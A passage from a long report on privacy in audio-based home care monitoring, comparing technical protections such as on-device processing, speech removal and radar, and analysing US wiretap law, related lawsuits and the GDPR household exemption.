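while a text alert needs about 100. A short message can still be intimate, however. "Crying, bedroom, 40 minutes" may reveal more than a mother wants her daughter to know.

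The main drawback of a device that sends only alerts is that nobody can listen to the sound to check them. If a dropped remote control sets off a fall alert, staff could recognise the mistake in seconds from a clip, but without one they must phone the client or send someone. Such a device therefore needs a more accurate classifier than one that sends clips. As a compromise, it could hold the clip in the home for an hour and release it only if the client doesn't answer the phone.

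Families also have to trust the company about where the processing happens, and the company can change this later, as Amazon did when it withdrew an on-device option for Alexa in 2025. Someone with technical skills could measure how much data the device sends over the home Wi-Fi, even if encryption hides the content. A steady stream would suggest that the device is sending audio, but light traffic would not rule out transcripts, because 10,000 words of conversation fit in about 60,000 bytes.

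### Apple's isolated buffer

Apple added hardware protection to on-device processing in the watches it announced in September 2026. Microphone audio goes into the Secure Exclave, a part of the watch's chip that is isolated from the rest of the system. New audio continuously replaces the old, according to an Apple privacy paper quoted by 9to5Mac. Apple says the operating system, apps, the wearer and the company cannot access this audio, and that the chip deletes it after processing.

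In November, Apple released beta versions of two features that turn audio into text, according to MacRumors' *watchOS 27.3 Brings Live Rewind and Siri Recap to Apple Watch* (2026). With Live Rewind, the wearer presses a button twice to see a transcript of the last 15 seconds. The transcript disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it.

Siri Recap summarises conversations through the day. A small model on the watch detects that people are talking, and the watch sends encrypted audio to a similar compartment in the iPhone. The phone transcribes the speech and condenses the transcript to less than half its length, removing filler words and hints of tone. Apple's cloud servers turn the condensed text into a summary, and Apple says it can't read or store anything there. The wearer can save a summary or have the app delete it after up to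 seven days.

If the buffer works as Apple describes, an app can't secretly copy the raw audio, and neither Apple employees nor police with a warrant can obtain a recording from Apple. Amazon's Alexa system had no such protection, and 30,000 employees could once open its recordings. But the buffer protects only the audio, and the text can contain the same private information.

Cox (2026), in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, describes wearing the watch over a long weekend with Siri Recap always on. The feature summarised a therapy session that Cox's partner was having and picked up parts of a phone call in another room. In a cafe, it summarised strangers' conversations that Cox had not consciously heard. Apple says the feature prioritises conversations the wearer takes part in. These were serious failures to do so, although one reporter's test of beta software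 can't show how often they happen.

A blogger quoted in Tsai's *Audio Intelligence* (2026) asked, "if there's a transcription, isn't that a type of saving?" Apple's best answer is that a summary resembles notes written after a conversation. It contains no voice or tone and does not label who spoke. But a person can write notes only about what they noticed, and names mentioned in conversation can still appear in the summary. Apple designed the feature to leave out financial details and identity numbers, but its examples of what is left out do not include health. Apple also warns that summaries may be wrong, and no audio remains to check them against.

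People nearby may not know they need to object. Rijo writes in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* (2026) that Live Rewind plays a chime only after they have spoken, and Siri Recap gives them no cue. Cox reports in *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch’s Always Listening AI Features* (2026) that New Hampshire's justice department is reviewing the technology.

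Consent would be even harder with a care monitor that used the same kind of buffer, because the summaries would go to a relative or an agency instead of someone who was in the room. The agency could truthfully promise never to store audio and still receive a written summary about the illness of Joan's friend.

### Removing speech and keeping other sounds

Another approach is to remove the words before any software stores or analyses the sound. The motivation for *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (Nicolaou and Efstratiou, 2026) came from a British project that put microphones in three care homes for 12 months to assess how residents with dementia walked and how likely they were to fall. Residents and carers were reluctant to consent because the microphones could capture conversations. The project therefore stopped recording whenever software detected speech, but a background radio could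 interrupt the monitoring for long periods.

Kirigami, a filter from 2024, also deletes whole stretches of sound that contain speech. Many sound classifiers work from a set of measurements instead of raw audio, but this alone does not protect speech enough. Kirigami's developers trained speech recognition software on those measurements, and it recovered more than half of the words, with an average word error rate of 44%.

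Nicolaou and Efstratiou remove speech from within the sound instead. Their software cuts the audio into overlapping slices of 32 milliseconds and splits each slice by pitch, which produces a grid. A neural network assigns every cell of the grid a number from 0 to 1, and the software multiplies the cell by that number. In symbols,

b̂ = iSTFT(M ⊙ X),

where *X* is the grid, *M* is the set of numbers from the network, ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell, and iSTFT turns the result back into sound. The output *b̂* is an estimate of the background without the speech. If Joan talks while she washes up, the network should assign low numbers to the cells where her voice dominates and high numbers to those where the plates do.

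The network learned from artificial mixtures of speech and background sound, so nobody had to record private conversations to train it. The speech came from people reading English aloud. The background sounds came from ESC-50, a public collection of 2,000 short clips in 50 categories, and from a week of recordings in a holiday home where one person lived alone. Nicolaou and Efstratiou tested the filter on speakers and background recordings that were almost all absent from its training data.

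They assumed that an attacker had the filtered audio and used ready-made software to detect speech, transcribe it with Whisper and match the voice to samples from known people. The table gives results for the holiday home with speech 5 decibels louder than the background, a common difference in everyday life.

| Measure | No protection | Muting during speech | Speech removal | Before adding speech |
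|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of activities (macro-F1) | 17.8 | 4.8 | 66.1 | 79.8 |
| Words Whisper recovered | 89.2% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| Equal error rate in matching the speaker | 4.0% | 48.0% | 40.9% | 49.8% |

Whisper matched 3% of the words by chance when no speech had been added, so the filter's true leak is about 4 words in 100. That is a large improvement, though a few words can include a name or a medicine. Some trace of the speaker's identity also remained, because the attacker did better than guessing, which would give an equal error rate of 50%. Muting hid identity better but made the activity recogniser almost useless, because the clips contained speech about half the time.

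Removing speech lowered activity recognition by 13.7 points in this test. Recognition of washing up, eating and cooking dropped most. The filter also weakened door knocks and snoring in the ESC-50 sounds. It might weaken the sound of a fall too, since a fall makes a short thud that resembles a knock, but Nicolaou and Efstratiou did not test falls.

A cry for help is a bigger problem, because a filter that perfectly removes speech would also remove "Help me". A designer could run a detector for a few distress phrases before the filter, but the device would then be analysing everyone's speech again, if only briefly.

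The results from real homes are less convincing. Volunteers recorded themselves with phones while they made breakfast, washed dishes and did other chores. One speech detector found speech in 8.5% of the audio before filtering and 2.7% after, but another still found it in 10.6% after filtering, down from 20.0%. The activity recogniser did no better than guessing in homes that were new to it, so the recordings can't show how well the filter preserves useful sounds.

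These recordings also exposed a fault in Whisper. In 138 ten-second stretches where none of three detectors found speech, it produced words 95% of the time. A care monitor that transcribed near-silence could add remarks that nobody had made to a client's record.

### What a voice reveals without words

A filter can make words harder to understand by blurring formants, the resonances of the mouth and throat that distinguish one vowel from another. If it leaves pitch, rhythm and loudness, the audio still carries clues to the speaker's identity and mood, just as someone who can't make out words through a wall can often tell which neighbour is talking and whether there is an argument. Sounds other than speech reveal routines, such as flushing the toilet four times a night or not boiling the kettle until noon. Nicolaou and Efstratiou deliberately keep such sounds, and they did not test whether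 an attacker could infer emotion, age or health from the filtered audio.

*FeatureSense* (Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues, 2025) tested how much speech still reveals about the speaker after processing by four existing privacy methods. The researchers trained classifiers to guess the speaker's gender, age group and ethnicity, using accent to judge ethnicity. Of the four methods, Kirigami leaked the least speech but the most information about the speaker. The researchers ran it at a medium setting, and a stricter one would delete more of the voice, but the test shows that hiding a speaker's words does not necessarily hide these traits.

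FeatureSense, the researchers' own method, never passes on audio. For each half-second of sound, the device computes simple measurements, such as loudness, the share of silence and the balance of high and low frequencies. The researchers left out formants, pitch and other measurements closely tied to speech, and also dropped two groups of measurements that helped a classifier guess gender. The device would send only the remaining numbers. The researchers assume an attacker on the receiving server who tries to work out who produced the sound.

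To score the leak, Chhaglani and colleagues divide the attacker's accuracy after protection, *A*, by the accuracy on raw audio, *R*, and average the results:

leakage = ⅓ × (*A*₁/*R*₁ + *A*₂/*R*₂ + *A*₃/*R*₃).

The three terms are for gender, age and ethnicity. A score of 1 means that the protection achieved nothing, but a score of 0 is not a realistic target. If an attacker is right 90% of the time on raw audio and 33% of the time after protection, which is the rate for guessing among three options, the score is 0.37 even though nothing leaks.

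On Common Voice, a large public collection of speech, the classifiers chose among three options for each trait and were right 30% of the time for gender, 40% for age and 31% for ethnicity. Only the accuracy for age was noticeably above chance. The measurements were still good enough to identify 81.2% of the ESC-50 sounds, compared with 71.4% to 74.9% for three of the older methods.

Lengthening the windows from half a second to a full second reduced leakage by 15.7%, but it also lowered accuracy on everyday sounds to 77.4%. Processing each half-second of sound takes only about 10 milliseconds.

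Chhaglani and colleagues did not test whether FeatureSense's output reveals health or emotion, an important gap for care. The output might still contain clues to illness, because it includes three measurements of voice quality, one of which clinicians often use to assess speech. The researchers checked for leaked speech only indirectly, by measuring how closely the output tracked formants, and did not try to recover words. If the method works, carers also cannot tell from its output whose cough the device detected.

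### Recording only the wearer

A microphone worn by one consenting person can avoid recording much of what others say. In *MeMic only has ears for you*, Bild describes MeMic, a prototype from the MIT Media Lab that switches on its microphone only when the wearer speaks. Bild does not report how often it switches on by mistake or misses the wearer's speech. If such a device uses an ordinary microphone, it may record anyone who talks over the wearer.

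A throat microphone rests against the wearer's neck and detects vibrations through the skin, so it barely picks up other voices in the room. Many consonants form in the mouth and reach the neck only weakly, so the sound is muffled and transcripts may be worse.

Neither design fully protects the other person in a conversation. If Joan says, "So the hospital found another lump, Susan?", Joan's words alone reveal Susan's medical information. The wearer's voice can also still be used to score mood, unless the device keeps only a few measurements of it.

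For safety, the larger drawback is that these microphones miss some signs of danger. A throat microphone could pick up a weak call for help that a pod in another room would miss, but it would not pick up a smoke alarm. A device that records only when its wearer speaks would record nothing if the wearer were unconscious. It also has the pendant's main weakness, since the person has to put it on and charge it.

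### Controls that people can check

Protections that run in software or inside a chip depend on trust. In *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security*, Do, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose controls that people can understand by looking at them. The user should be able to change the sensor's state by hand and see that it has changed. The sensor should also switch off when the user has finished with it, and switch back on only through a deliberate action.

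Tape over a webcam is appealing because people know it blocks the camera's view. Covering a microphone gives much weaker protection, because sound passes through thin covers and even closed doors. A towel over the monitoring device may muffle speech without making it private.

Cutting a microphone's power works better. Candid Mic, described by Do and colleagues, is a wireless microphone powered by light and housed in a hinged case. The wire from the power source crosses the hinge in plain view, and closing the case separates the wire and cuts the power. An indicator is green when power is flowing and magenta when it isn't. The indicator material itself changes colour, so an attacker can't fake the signal through software.

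In an experiment with 16 people who worried about secret recording, participants trusted Candid Mic more than an ordinary smart speaker with a mute button. This result does not show how much recording the device prevents. Do and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest maker could hide a small store of energy inside the device so that it kept recording after the wire separated. They call this kind of false reassurance "privacy theater".

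Their principles are also a poor fit for care monitoring. A sensor that starts only when someone deliberately turns it on can't help a person who falls without warning. A timer could restore the power if Joan forgot to, but then she would have to trust the timer.

Do and colleagues designed their controls for the device's owners, and note that giving bystanders control of someone else's sensor can cause friction. A visible break in the wire would still let a visitor see that the pod was off without taking Joan's word for it.

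### Radar and motion sensors

A sensor without a microphone can't record a conversation. Radar units such as Vayyar Care send out radio waves and analyse the reflections to work out where a person is and whether they are upright or on the floor. Most motion sensors detect body heat moving across their field of view. The table compares what each can pick up in principle, not how accurately products perform.

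| Event | Microphone | Radar | Motion sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fall | Detects the thud | Detects the change of position | Detects only the lack of movement afterwards |
| Quiet slide to the floor | Often misses it | Can detect it if the person is in range | Detects only the lack of movement afterwards |
| Call for help from bed | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| New cough | Detects it | Unlikely to identify it | Misses it |
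| Up and about at night | Detects some sounds | Detects movement in its room | Detects movement between rooms |

A motion sensor can't easily distinguish a person lying on the floor from one who is asleep or out. Radar can, but a large piece of furniture or a second person may cause errors, and every room where falls need to be detected needs its own unit. Both sensors also record visitors' movements, and a log showing two people in the bedroom overnight is private even without sound.

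A household could keep the microphone powered off until the radar detects a possible fall. If the radar raised three false alarms a day and each turned the microphone on for 30 seconds, the microphone would run for 90 seconds a day because of false alarms, or about 0.1% of the time. Staff could listen for an answer before sending anyone. This setup would miss someone who called for help from bed, so they would still need a button within reach.

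### How the methods compare

The entries below assume that each method works as its designers intend.

| Method | Unintended capture | Non-registered occupants | Emotional inference | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-device processing, alerts only | False alerts, but no audio leaves the home | Their sounds can cause alerts | Possible if the device computes mood labels | Alerts remain |
| Apple's buffer with summaries | Deletes audio, but unwanted summaries can remain | Their words can appear in summaries | Reduced, since no voice remains and the text loses its tone | Text remains; wearer can set automatic deletion |
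| Speech removal | Removes most words but keeps other sounds | Protects everyone's words, less so when two people talk at once | Not tested | Operator decides how long to keep filtered audio |
| FeatureSense | Sends measurements instead of audio | Hides most clues to gender and accent | Not tested | Operator decides how long to keep measurements |
| Wearer-only microphone | Leaves out most background speech | Mostly protects them, except for what the wearer repeats | Wearer's voice remains exposed | Operator decides how long to keep audio |
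| Visible power switch | None while off | Protects them if someone uses it | None while off | No effect on earlier recordings |
| Radar or motion sensor | No speech, but unneeded movement data | Records their movements | No voice, though routines may hint at mood | Movement logs remain |

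## United States law on recording conversations at home

Any monitor with a microphone may fall under American laws on recording and eavesdropping, unlike radar, which picks up no speech. The federal Wiretap Act of 1968 sets a national minimum, and some states have stricter laws. Under these laws, unlike the voiceprint statutes, whether a recording is legal depends mainly on who took part in the conversation and which of them agreed to the recording.

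### One-party consent under federal law

The act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept an oral communication, punishable by up to five years in prison. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* limit "oral communication" to speech by someone who justifiably expects that nobody is intercepting it. Ordinary talk in a living room would normally qualify. Intercepting means using a device to acquire the contents of the communication.

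The prohibition in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) has an exception called one-party consent. A private person may record a conversation if they take part in it or if one participant agrees beforehand. The other participants need not know. A daughter who installs a pod from another city doesn't take part in her father's conversations with his care worker, so her own consent doesn't count.

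One-party consent doesn't protect someone who records in order to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue). For example, if a son gets his father's permission to record the care worker because he hopes to blackmail her with something she says, that permission doesn't make the recording lawful.

A person who had no part in illegally intercepting a conversation still commits a crime by using or disclosing it if they know, or have reason to know, how it was obtained. An agency manager who forwards a clip to the family could therefore be liable, along with the company whose microphone captured it.

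### All-party consent in California

*Section 632* of the California Penal Code (2024) requires the consent of every participant before anyone uses an "electronic amplifying or recording device" to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication. The rule covers conversations in person and by phone. A conversation is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any participant wants it to stay among the participants, unless they may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it.

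In California, a first offence carries a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, imprisonment or both. According to the law firm David P. Shapiro Law, people who are recorded illegally can also sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater. If a court treated each saved clip as a violation, 20 clips of one care worker would cost $100,000. Courts can't admit an illegal recording as evidence, except to prove that the illegal recording took place, so a family that records secretly to prove neglect could be unable to use the recording in court. However, a participant in a conversation may record it to gather evidence of certain serious crimes by another participant, including violent felonies.

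*Section 631* of the California Penal Code (2023), a wiretapping law, prohibits tapping a telephone line, and learning the contents of a message in transit without the consent of everyone involved. It also covers anyone who helps or employs another person to do so, such as a business that hires a supplier. Conversation in a living room doesn't travel over a wire, so section 632 fits a home monitor better.

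Businesses hoped that a 2026 bill, SB 690, would weaken these rules. The National Law Review's *SENATE BILL 690 AMENDED* (2026) reports that legislators removed the bill's broad exemption for recording with a "commercial business purpose" in July. The governor signed the bill on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 690* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It limits private lawsuits over tools that websites and apps use to log connection data, but the law firm Venable (2026) notes that it does not affect claims under sections 631 and 632.

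*State AGs Have Some Questions About the Always-Listening Apple Watch* (Dellinger, 2026) counts at least 11 states that require everyone's consent to record a conversation. *Senior Living Gets AI That Records Residents in October* (Miner, 2026) lists 12, including Washington. Counts differ partly because some states have mixed rules. Connecticut's criminal law, for example, requires only one participant's consent to record an in-person conversation, but its civil law requires everyone's consent to record a phone call.

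### One household under both sets of rules

Suppose a father has agreed to a recording pod from his care agency. In the morning he tells his care worker how he slept. In the afternoon he naps in the bedroom while she sits in the living room with a visiting neighbour, who talks about her divorce. The pod saves a clip of each conversation, and nobody has told either woman that it is there.

Under federal law, the father's consent makes the morning recording lawful unless the person recording has a criminal or tortious purpose. In California, the care worker must also consent if the conversation is confidential. Akin Gump's *California Supreme Court Increases Privacy Protections for Covered Cellular Communications* discusses *Flanagan v. Flanagan*, in which the court held that a conversation is confidential if one participant reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. The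 worker could have that expectation even though the father knows about the pod.

The afternoon recording is a problem under both federal and California law because neither participant in the conversation has agreed to it. The father owns the house, but he isn't part of the conversation, so his consent doesn't cover it. The federal one-party consent rule is more permissive than California's law only when at least one participant has agreed.

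The agency would have two defences under federal law. It could argue that a care worker should expect monitoring in a client's home, which would be more convincing if someone had told her about the pod. It could also argue that it meant to capture signs of danger and recorded the neighbour by accident. This second argument would be weak if the agency knew that the pod listens all day and saves ordinary talk about sleep or hospital visits.

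If the care worker had read a staff notice about the pod and carried on working, a court could infer consent from that behaviour. The Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions* argues that consent can be implied if the interception protects people or an institution, it captures only the minimum necessary for that purpose, and a participant has received notice. It cites a 1968 Senate report which assumed that people impliedly consent to security devices in banks and apartment houses. This view guides federal prosecutors but doesn't bind a judge in a civil case. A pod that saves only cries for help would also meet the minimum-capture condition more easily than one with a long list of triggers.

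If the worker's implied consent is valid, federal law allows the afternoon recording even though the neighbour doesn't know about it. California also requires the neighbour's consent. A sign might make it unreasonable for her to expect privacy, but only if she could be expected to notice and understand it. Miner reports that Maryland's health care bar has advised providers who use AI to document appointments to get affirmative, documented consent, because a posted notice probably won't be enough.

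If the father can't decide for himself, the question is whether a guardian can consent for him. In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a federal appeals court accepted that a parent could consent on a young child's behalf to recording the child's phone calls, if the parent reasonably and in good faith believed that recording was necessary for the child's best interests. A court might apply the same reasoning to an adult's guardian, particularly if the guardian's powers clearly cover the decision. Even then, the guardian's consent would only replace the father's, so it wouldn't cover conversations he takes no part in, such as those held while he is asleep in another room.

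The table assumes that the conversations would otherwise be private and that nobody has a criminal or tortious purpose.

| Who is talking | Federal law | California |
|---|---|---|
| Father, who agreed, and worker, who doesn't know | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Father, whose guardian agreed, and worker, who doesn't know | Lawful if the court accepts the guardian's consent | Unlawful |
| Worker and visitor, neither of whom knows | Unlawful if the recording was intentional | Unlawful if the recording was intentional |
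| Worker, who knows and carries on, and visitor, who doesn't know | Probably lawful | Unlawful |
| Worker and visitor, who both know and carry on | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |

HIPAA doesn't change these results. Miner points out that the law can allow a provider to record treatment without the patient's consent, but state eavesdropping law may still prohibit the recording.

### When a supplier counts as a separate listener

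California's courts don't treat a participant as wiretapping their own conversation. Suppliers of recording software therefore argue that they are only a tool, like a tape recorder a participant has switched on. Plaintiffs reply that a supplier becomes a separate listener when it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Training AI models matters to this dispute because an AI company may use conversations to improve a product it sells to others, while a tape recorder's manufacturer gains nothing from what customers record.

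Federal judges in California have disagreed about the test. Some ask whether the supplier actually used the conversation for itself, and others ask whether it was capable of doing so. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a 2025 case about AI for call centres, the judge chose the capability test. A contract that bars training on the audio would help a supplier under either test, but a judge applying the capability test might also ask whether technical limits prevent the supplier from using the audio.

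*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes two cases pending in 2026 that raise the issue, although neither concerns home care. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman alleges that she phoned a Chipotle restaurant and that SoundHound's voice agent answered, transcribed the call and took her name and credit card details. She was notified that the call would be recorded, but she argues that the notice didn't disclose that an AI company was receiving her words and keeping them to improve its models. Her lawyers cite SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence that the company is more than the restaurant's tool.

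*Chamberlain v. Granola* concerns software that transcribes online meetings by capturing sound from one user's microphone and speakers. No visible assistant joins the meeting, and Granola allegedly advertises this as an advantage. Granola can notify the other participants, but only if the user turns this on. According to the complaint, Granola also uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models by default on some plans, and people without accounts can't opt out. Similarly, a visitor near a care monitor may be recorded without being told and have no way to opt out of how the recording is used.

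The tool defence is harder to make for a home monitor. The restaurant takes part in the call, so SoundHound can claim to be an extension of a participant. When a care worker talks to a neighbour about a divorce, neither the agency nor the sleeping client is a participant, so acting as a tool for either doesn't make Sensi one. The agency could argue that it takes part through its employee, but a divorce isn't agency business. The defence is stronger for the father's own conversations if he chose the monitor himself.

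The plaintiff in *Chamberlain* also invokes the federal exception for criminal or tortious purposes, arguing that Granola can't rely on its user's consent because the recording breaks California law. Taken literally, this argument would make federal law require all-party consent in every state whose own law requires it. Bleicher and Landis say the exception requires an independent criminal or tortious act, which would mean a wrong beyond the recording itself. The plaintiff may do better by arguing that Granola's later use of the data was a separate wrong.

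A lawsuit fails in federal court if the plaintiff can't show a concrete injury, even if the legal theory is strong. In *Thele v. Google*, a case about AI features in Gmail and other services, the court dismissed a complaint in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that the AI had accessed. The plaintiffs have since amended the complaint. A neighbour who has never seen Sensi's stored clips could have the same difficulty.

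Miner reports that patients have sued Sharp HealthCare, Sutter Health and MemorialCare over an AI tool that allegedly recorded appointments without consent. The complaint against Sharp also alleges that the software wrote in patients' charts that they had agreed. These claims are unproven, but they suggest that a care agency should be able to show who asked for consent and when, instead of relying on a chart entry that software adds automatically.

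### People without accounts in the voice-assistant cases

*Garner v. Amazon* contains the most detailed ruling on people who live with a listening device that someone else registered. Alexa users sued Amazon in Seattle in 2021. In July 2025, Judge Robert Lasnik allowed people who had registered devices to bring a nationwide class action under Washington's consumer protection law. He refused to let people who had not registered form classes under state wiretap laws because, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025), they had no method for working out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person.

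On 31 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ended the consumer claim in its *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Amazon had disclosed that false activations happened, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that they had read the disclosures they called misleading. None had tried to delete a recording, so they couldn't show harm from Amazon's deletion failures, which were also part of the government's case over children's recordings.

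The judge let three people who had not registered Alexa devices keep their individual wiretap claims over false activations. Amazon's terms claimed to cover everyone who used Alexa on the account, but the judge ruled that using a device someone else bought doesn't bind a person to its contract. This undermines Sensi's sample wording, in which the user consents for "any other person entering your premises". For people who had no contract with Amazon, the judge applied the law of the place where the recording happened.

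A spouse can still be bound by terms the other spouse accepted. Michael McNealy lost his wiretap claims because he and his wife bought an Alexa device together and he had authorised her to set up electronics on his behalf. Lorlie Tesoriero's husband bought and set up their device, and Amazon couldn't prove that she had authorised him to accept its terms for her. A wife who helps choose her husband's care monitor could be in McNealy's position.

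Tesoriero's case also shows how continued use of a device can imply consent once a person knows it may record by mistake. Using Alexa and making a voice profile did not prove that she knew it could accidentally record household conversations. But she did know by the time she sued in 2021, and she went on living with the device and using it, so the judge found that she had impliedly consented to later recordings. Her Washington claim therefore covers only recordings made before the lawsuit.

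That reasoning is worrying for a care recipient's wife, because a court might conclude that she agreed to the pod by staying in her own home after being told about it. She would have a better argument than Tesoriero if she had objected and never used the pod, but the ruling doesn't decide such a case.

Amazon also argued that it did not intercept anything intentionally, because false activations are accidents. The judge left that question for trial. An Alexa device makes about 2.4 million decisions a month about whether it has detected the wake word, and is wrong about once in a million. This gives

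2,400,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2.4

false activations a month, which fits the plaintiffs' estimate of one to three. The judge noted that Amazon had sold the devices knowing that about 1% of recordings were false activations. A company that designs a monitor to save conversation about medication would find it harder to call such recordings accidental.

Some of Tesoriero's recordings may be too short or unintelligible to count as conversations under Washington law, so a court would have to examine them one by one. A 15-second clip from a care monitor is more likely to contain a few complete sentences.

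*Garner* is ongoing. In April 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to restore their consumer claim (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Alexa Users Seek To Revive Class Deception Claims*). Amazon opposed the request on 15 May, the latest development listed in Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

Apple settled *Lopez v. Apple*, a lawsuit over accidental Siri recordings, for $95 million without admitting wrongdoing. According to Consumer Reports, claimants had to have owned a Siri device in the United States between September 2014 and the end of 2024, and to state that Siri had activated unintentionally during a private conversation. Visitors who owned no such device could not claim, even if a friend's iPhone had recorded them. Lowey's *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million* reports that the judge gave final approval in October 2025. An appeal ended that November,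 and Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement* gave a payment date in January 2026. According to 9to5Mac, people received about $8.02 per device, for up to five devices.

According to PPC Land, Google's proposed $68 million settlement has one class for people who bought Google-made devices and another for Google Assistant users and members of their households. The household class covers people whose speech Google recorded after a false activation or disclosed to outside reviewers. The court had earlier refused to certify privacy classes for trial, so the settlement offers household members something they might not have won in court. Visitors and care workers who don't live in the home or use the Assistant appear to get nothing.

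The judge gave the Google settlement preliminary approval in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026). The claim period closed on 27 August. On 26 September, *Google Assistant $68M Settlement* (Levine, 2026) listed the case as awaiting a final hearing on 1 October, with estimated payments of $32 to $80 per device. Because Apple and Google both settled, neither case produced a final ruling on whether a false activation is illegal interception.

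### Analysing speech without saving it

Federal law on intercepting conversations may apply even to a device that makes no audio recording. Apple says that Live Rewind and Siri Recap, the Apple Watch features that turn nearby speech into text, "do not create audio recordings". But the federal definition of interception covers the "aural or other acquisition" of a conversation's contents, and doesn't mention storage. Contents include any information about the conversation's "substance, purport, or meaning". A summary of what a neighbour said about their divorce seems to fit that description, even if the device deletes the audio immediately.

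Some analysis probably falls outside the federal definition. In 1986, Congress removed the identity of the speakers and the existence of the conversation from the definition of "contents". Software that detects only that two people are talking, or which registered speaker is one of them, might therefore acquire no contents. Transcription software plainly does acquire them, but software that scores mood is harder to classify because tone can change the meaning of what someone says.

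California prohibits eavesdropping as well as recording, so section 632 can apply to a company even if it saves no audio. The company could argue that a device that only analyses speech is neither an "amplifying" nor a "recording" device. A plaintiff could reply that a rolling buffer records sound, if only for a few seconds. Courts have not yet settled this question for always-listening devices.

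In the Ukrainian-language article *Нові пристрої зі штучним інтелектом можуть наражати користувачів на небезпеку* (Сизов, 2026), Colin Zick of the law firm Foley Hoag takes the broader view that a device that continuously turns speech into a written summary could fall under Massachusetts law even if it saves no audio. Daniel Pi, a law professor at the University of New Hampshire, thinks the same about the Apple features under his state's law, which also covers "aural or other acquisition". He adds that the person wearing the watch could be liable, though he would be surprised if prosecutors brought a case where nobody was harmed. With a care monitor, the equivalent of the wearer would be the agency or relative who switched it on.

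New Hampshire, which requires everyone's consent, may be the first state to test the question. In December 2026 its Department of Justice told Cox that its Data Privacy Unit was reviewing the Apple features and had contacted the company. The department has not accused Apple of breaking the law. Its statement mentions technology that "may capture or retain" audio, which suggests the review covers more than saved recordings. The Illinois attorney general's office encouraged affected consumers to file complaints but did not announce a review.

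Lawmakers have started to discuss always-listening devices, mainly wearable ones. According to a post on the Privacy Forum mailing list, California is considering legislation on wearables. Ilana Beller of the consumer group Public Citizen told Cox that she had raised the Apple features at a meeting of around 80 state lawmakers and staff. A law limited to wearables would not cover a pod plugged into a wall socket, even though the pod may listen to the same visitor for longer.

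### Vermont and the resident's room

Miner notes that Vermont has no general wiretap statute, so the federal one-party rule is the main limit on private recording there. But the Vermont Supreme Court's *State v. Geraw* (2002) contains a strong argument against secret recording in a home.

Two detectives visited John Geraw in April 2000 to question him about alleged sexual acts with a foster child. They identified themselves, and he invited them to sit at his kitchen table, but they did not tell him they were recording the conversation. The court ruled that the state constitution prohibits police from secretly recording an interview in someone's home without a warrant, and upheld the exclusion of the tape.

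The state argued that Geraw had no reason to expect privacy because he knew he was talking to police officers who could repeat his words. The court replied that a person who risks having a remark repeated has not agreed to expose "every inflection or laugh or aside" to strangers. It also quoted a Massachusetts ruling: "No one talks to a recorder as he talks to a person." A care home resident could make the same argument about a care worker. She may expect the worker to tell a nurse that she slept badly, but not expect an agency to receive a recording of how she said it.

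*Geraw* did not concern a care home, but there is a good case for treating a resident's room as her home, since she sleeps there and may have nowhere else to talk privately. The case is weaker if she shares the room or staff often come in unannounced. For shared rooms, some states have laws requiring the roommate's consent to monitoring.

The court limited its ruling to police interviews in the home, and the part of the constitution it applied protects people from the government, so a private care company would not violate it merely by recording a resident. Miner leaves open whether the court's reasoning could extend to a private caregiver. In an ordinary privacy lawsuit, the resident could still cite that reasoning to show that she reasonably expected nobody to record her. The company's best answer would be that, unlike the detectives, it had told her about the microphone.

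## European and British law on home audio and emotion recognition

European data protection law depends more on who decides why and how to use a recording than on who took part in the conversation, unlike American eavesdropping law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls that person or organisation the data controller, and gives it duties towards everyone it can identify from the data, including visitors it has never met. Britain kept a close copy, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU.

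Joan's pod saved a clip of a friend talking about a hospital appointment. Suppose Joan lives in Leeds and her daughter receives the care agency's alerts.

### When a family is exempt

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person engaged in "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone who filmed a birthday party would need a legal basis for recording each guest.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted an earlier version of the exemption in *Case C-212/13 Ryneš* (2014). Attackers had repeatedly broken the windows of the Ryneš family's house in the Czech Republic. According to WiredGov's *CJEU* (2014), Mr Ryneš installed a camera that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. One of two suspects it recorded in October 2007 challenged the recording. The CJEU ruled that the exemption is narrow and doesn't cover a camera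 that films public space. The ruling did not make the recording illegal, because a controller can have a legitimate interest in protecting his family and property.

A microphone in Joan's living room isn't aimed at a street. If her daughter bought a recorder that stored all the sound in the house, and only the family listened to the recordings, the exemption would probably apply even to clips of the friend. But sound passes through walls, and a British case shows why that matters for the exemption.

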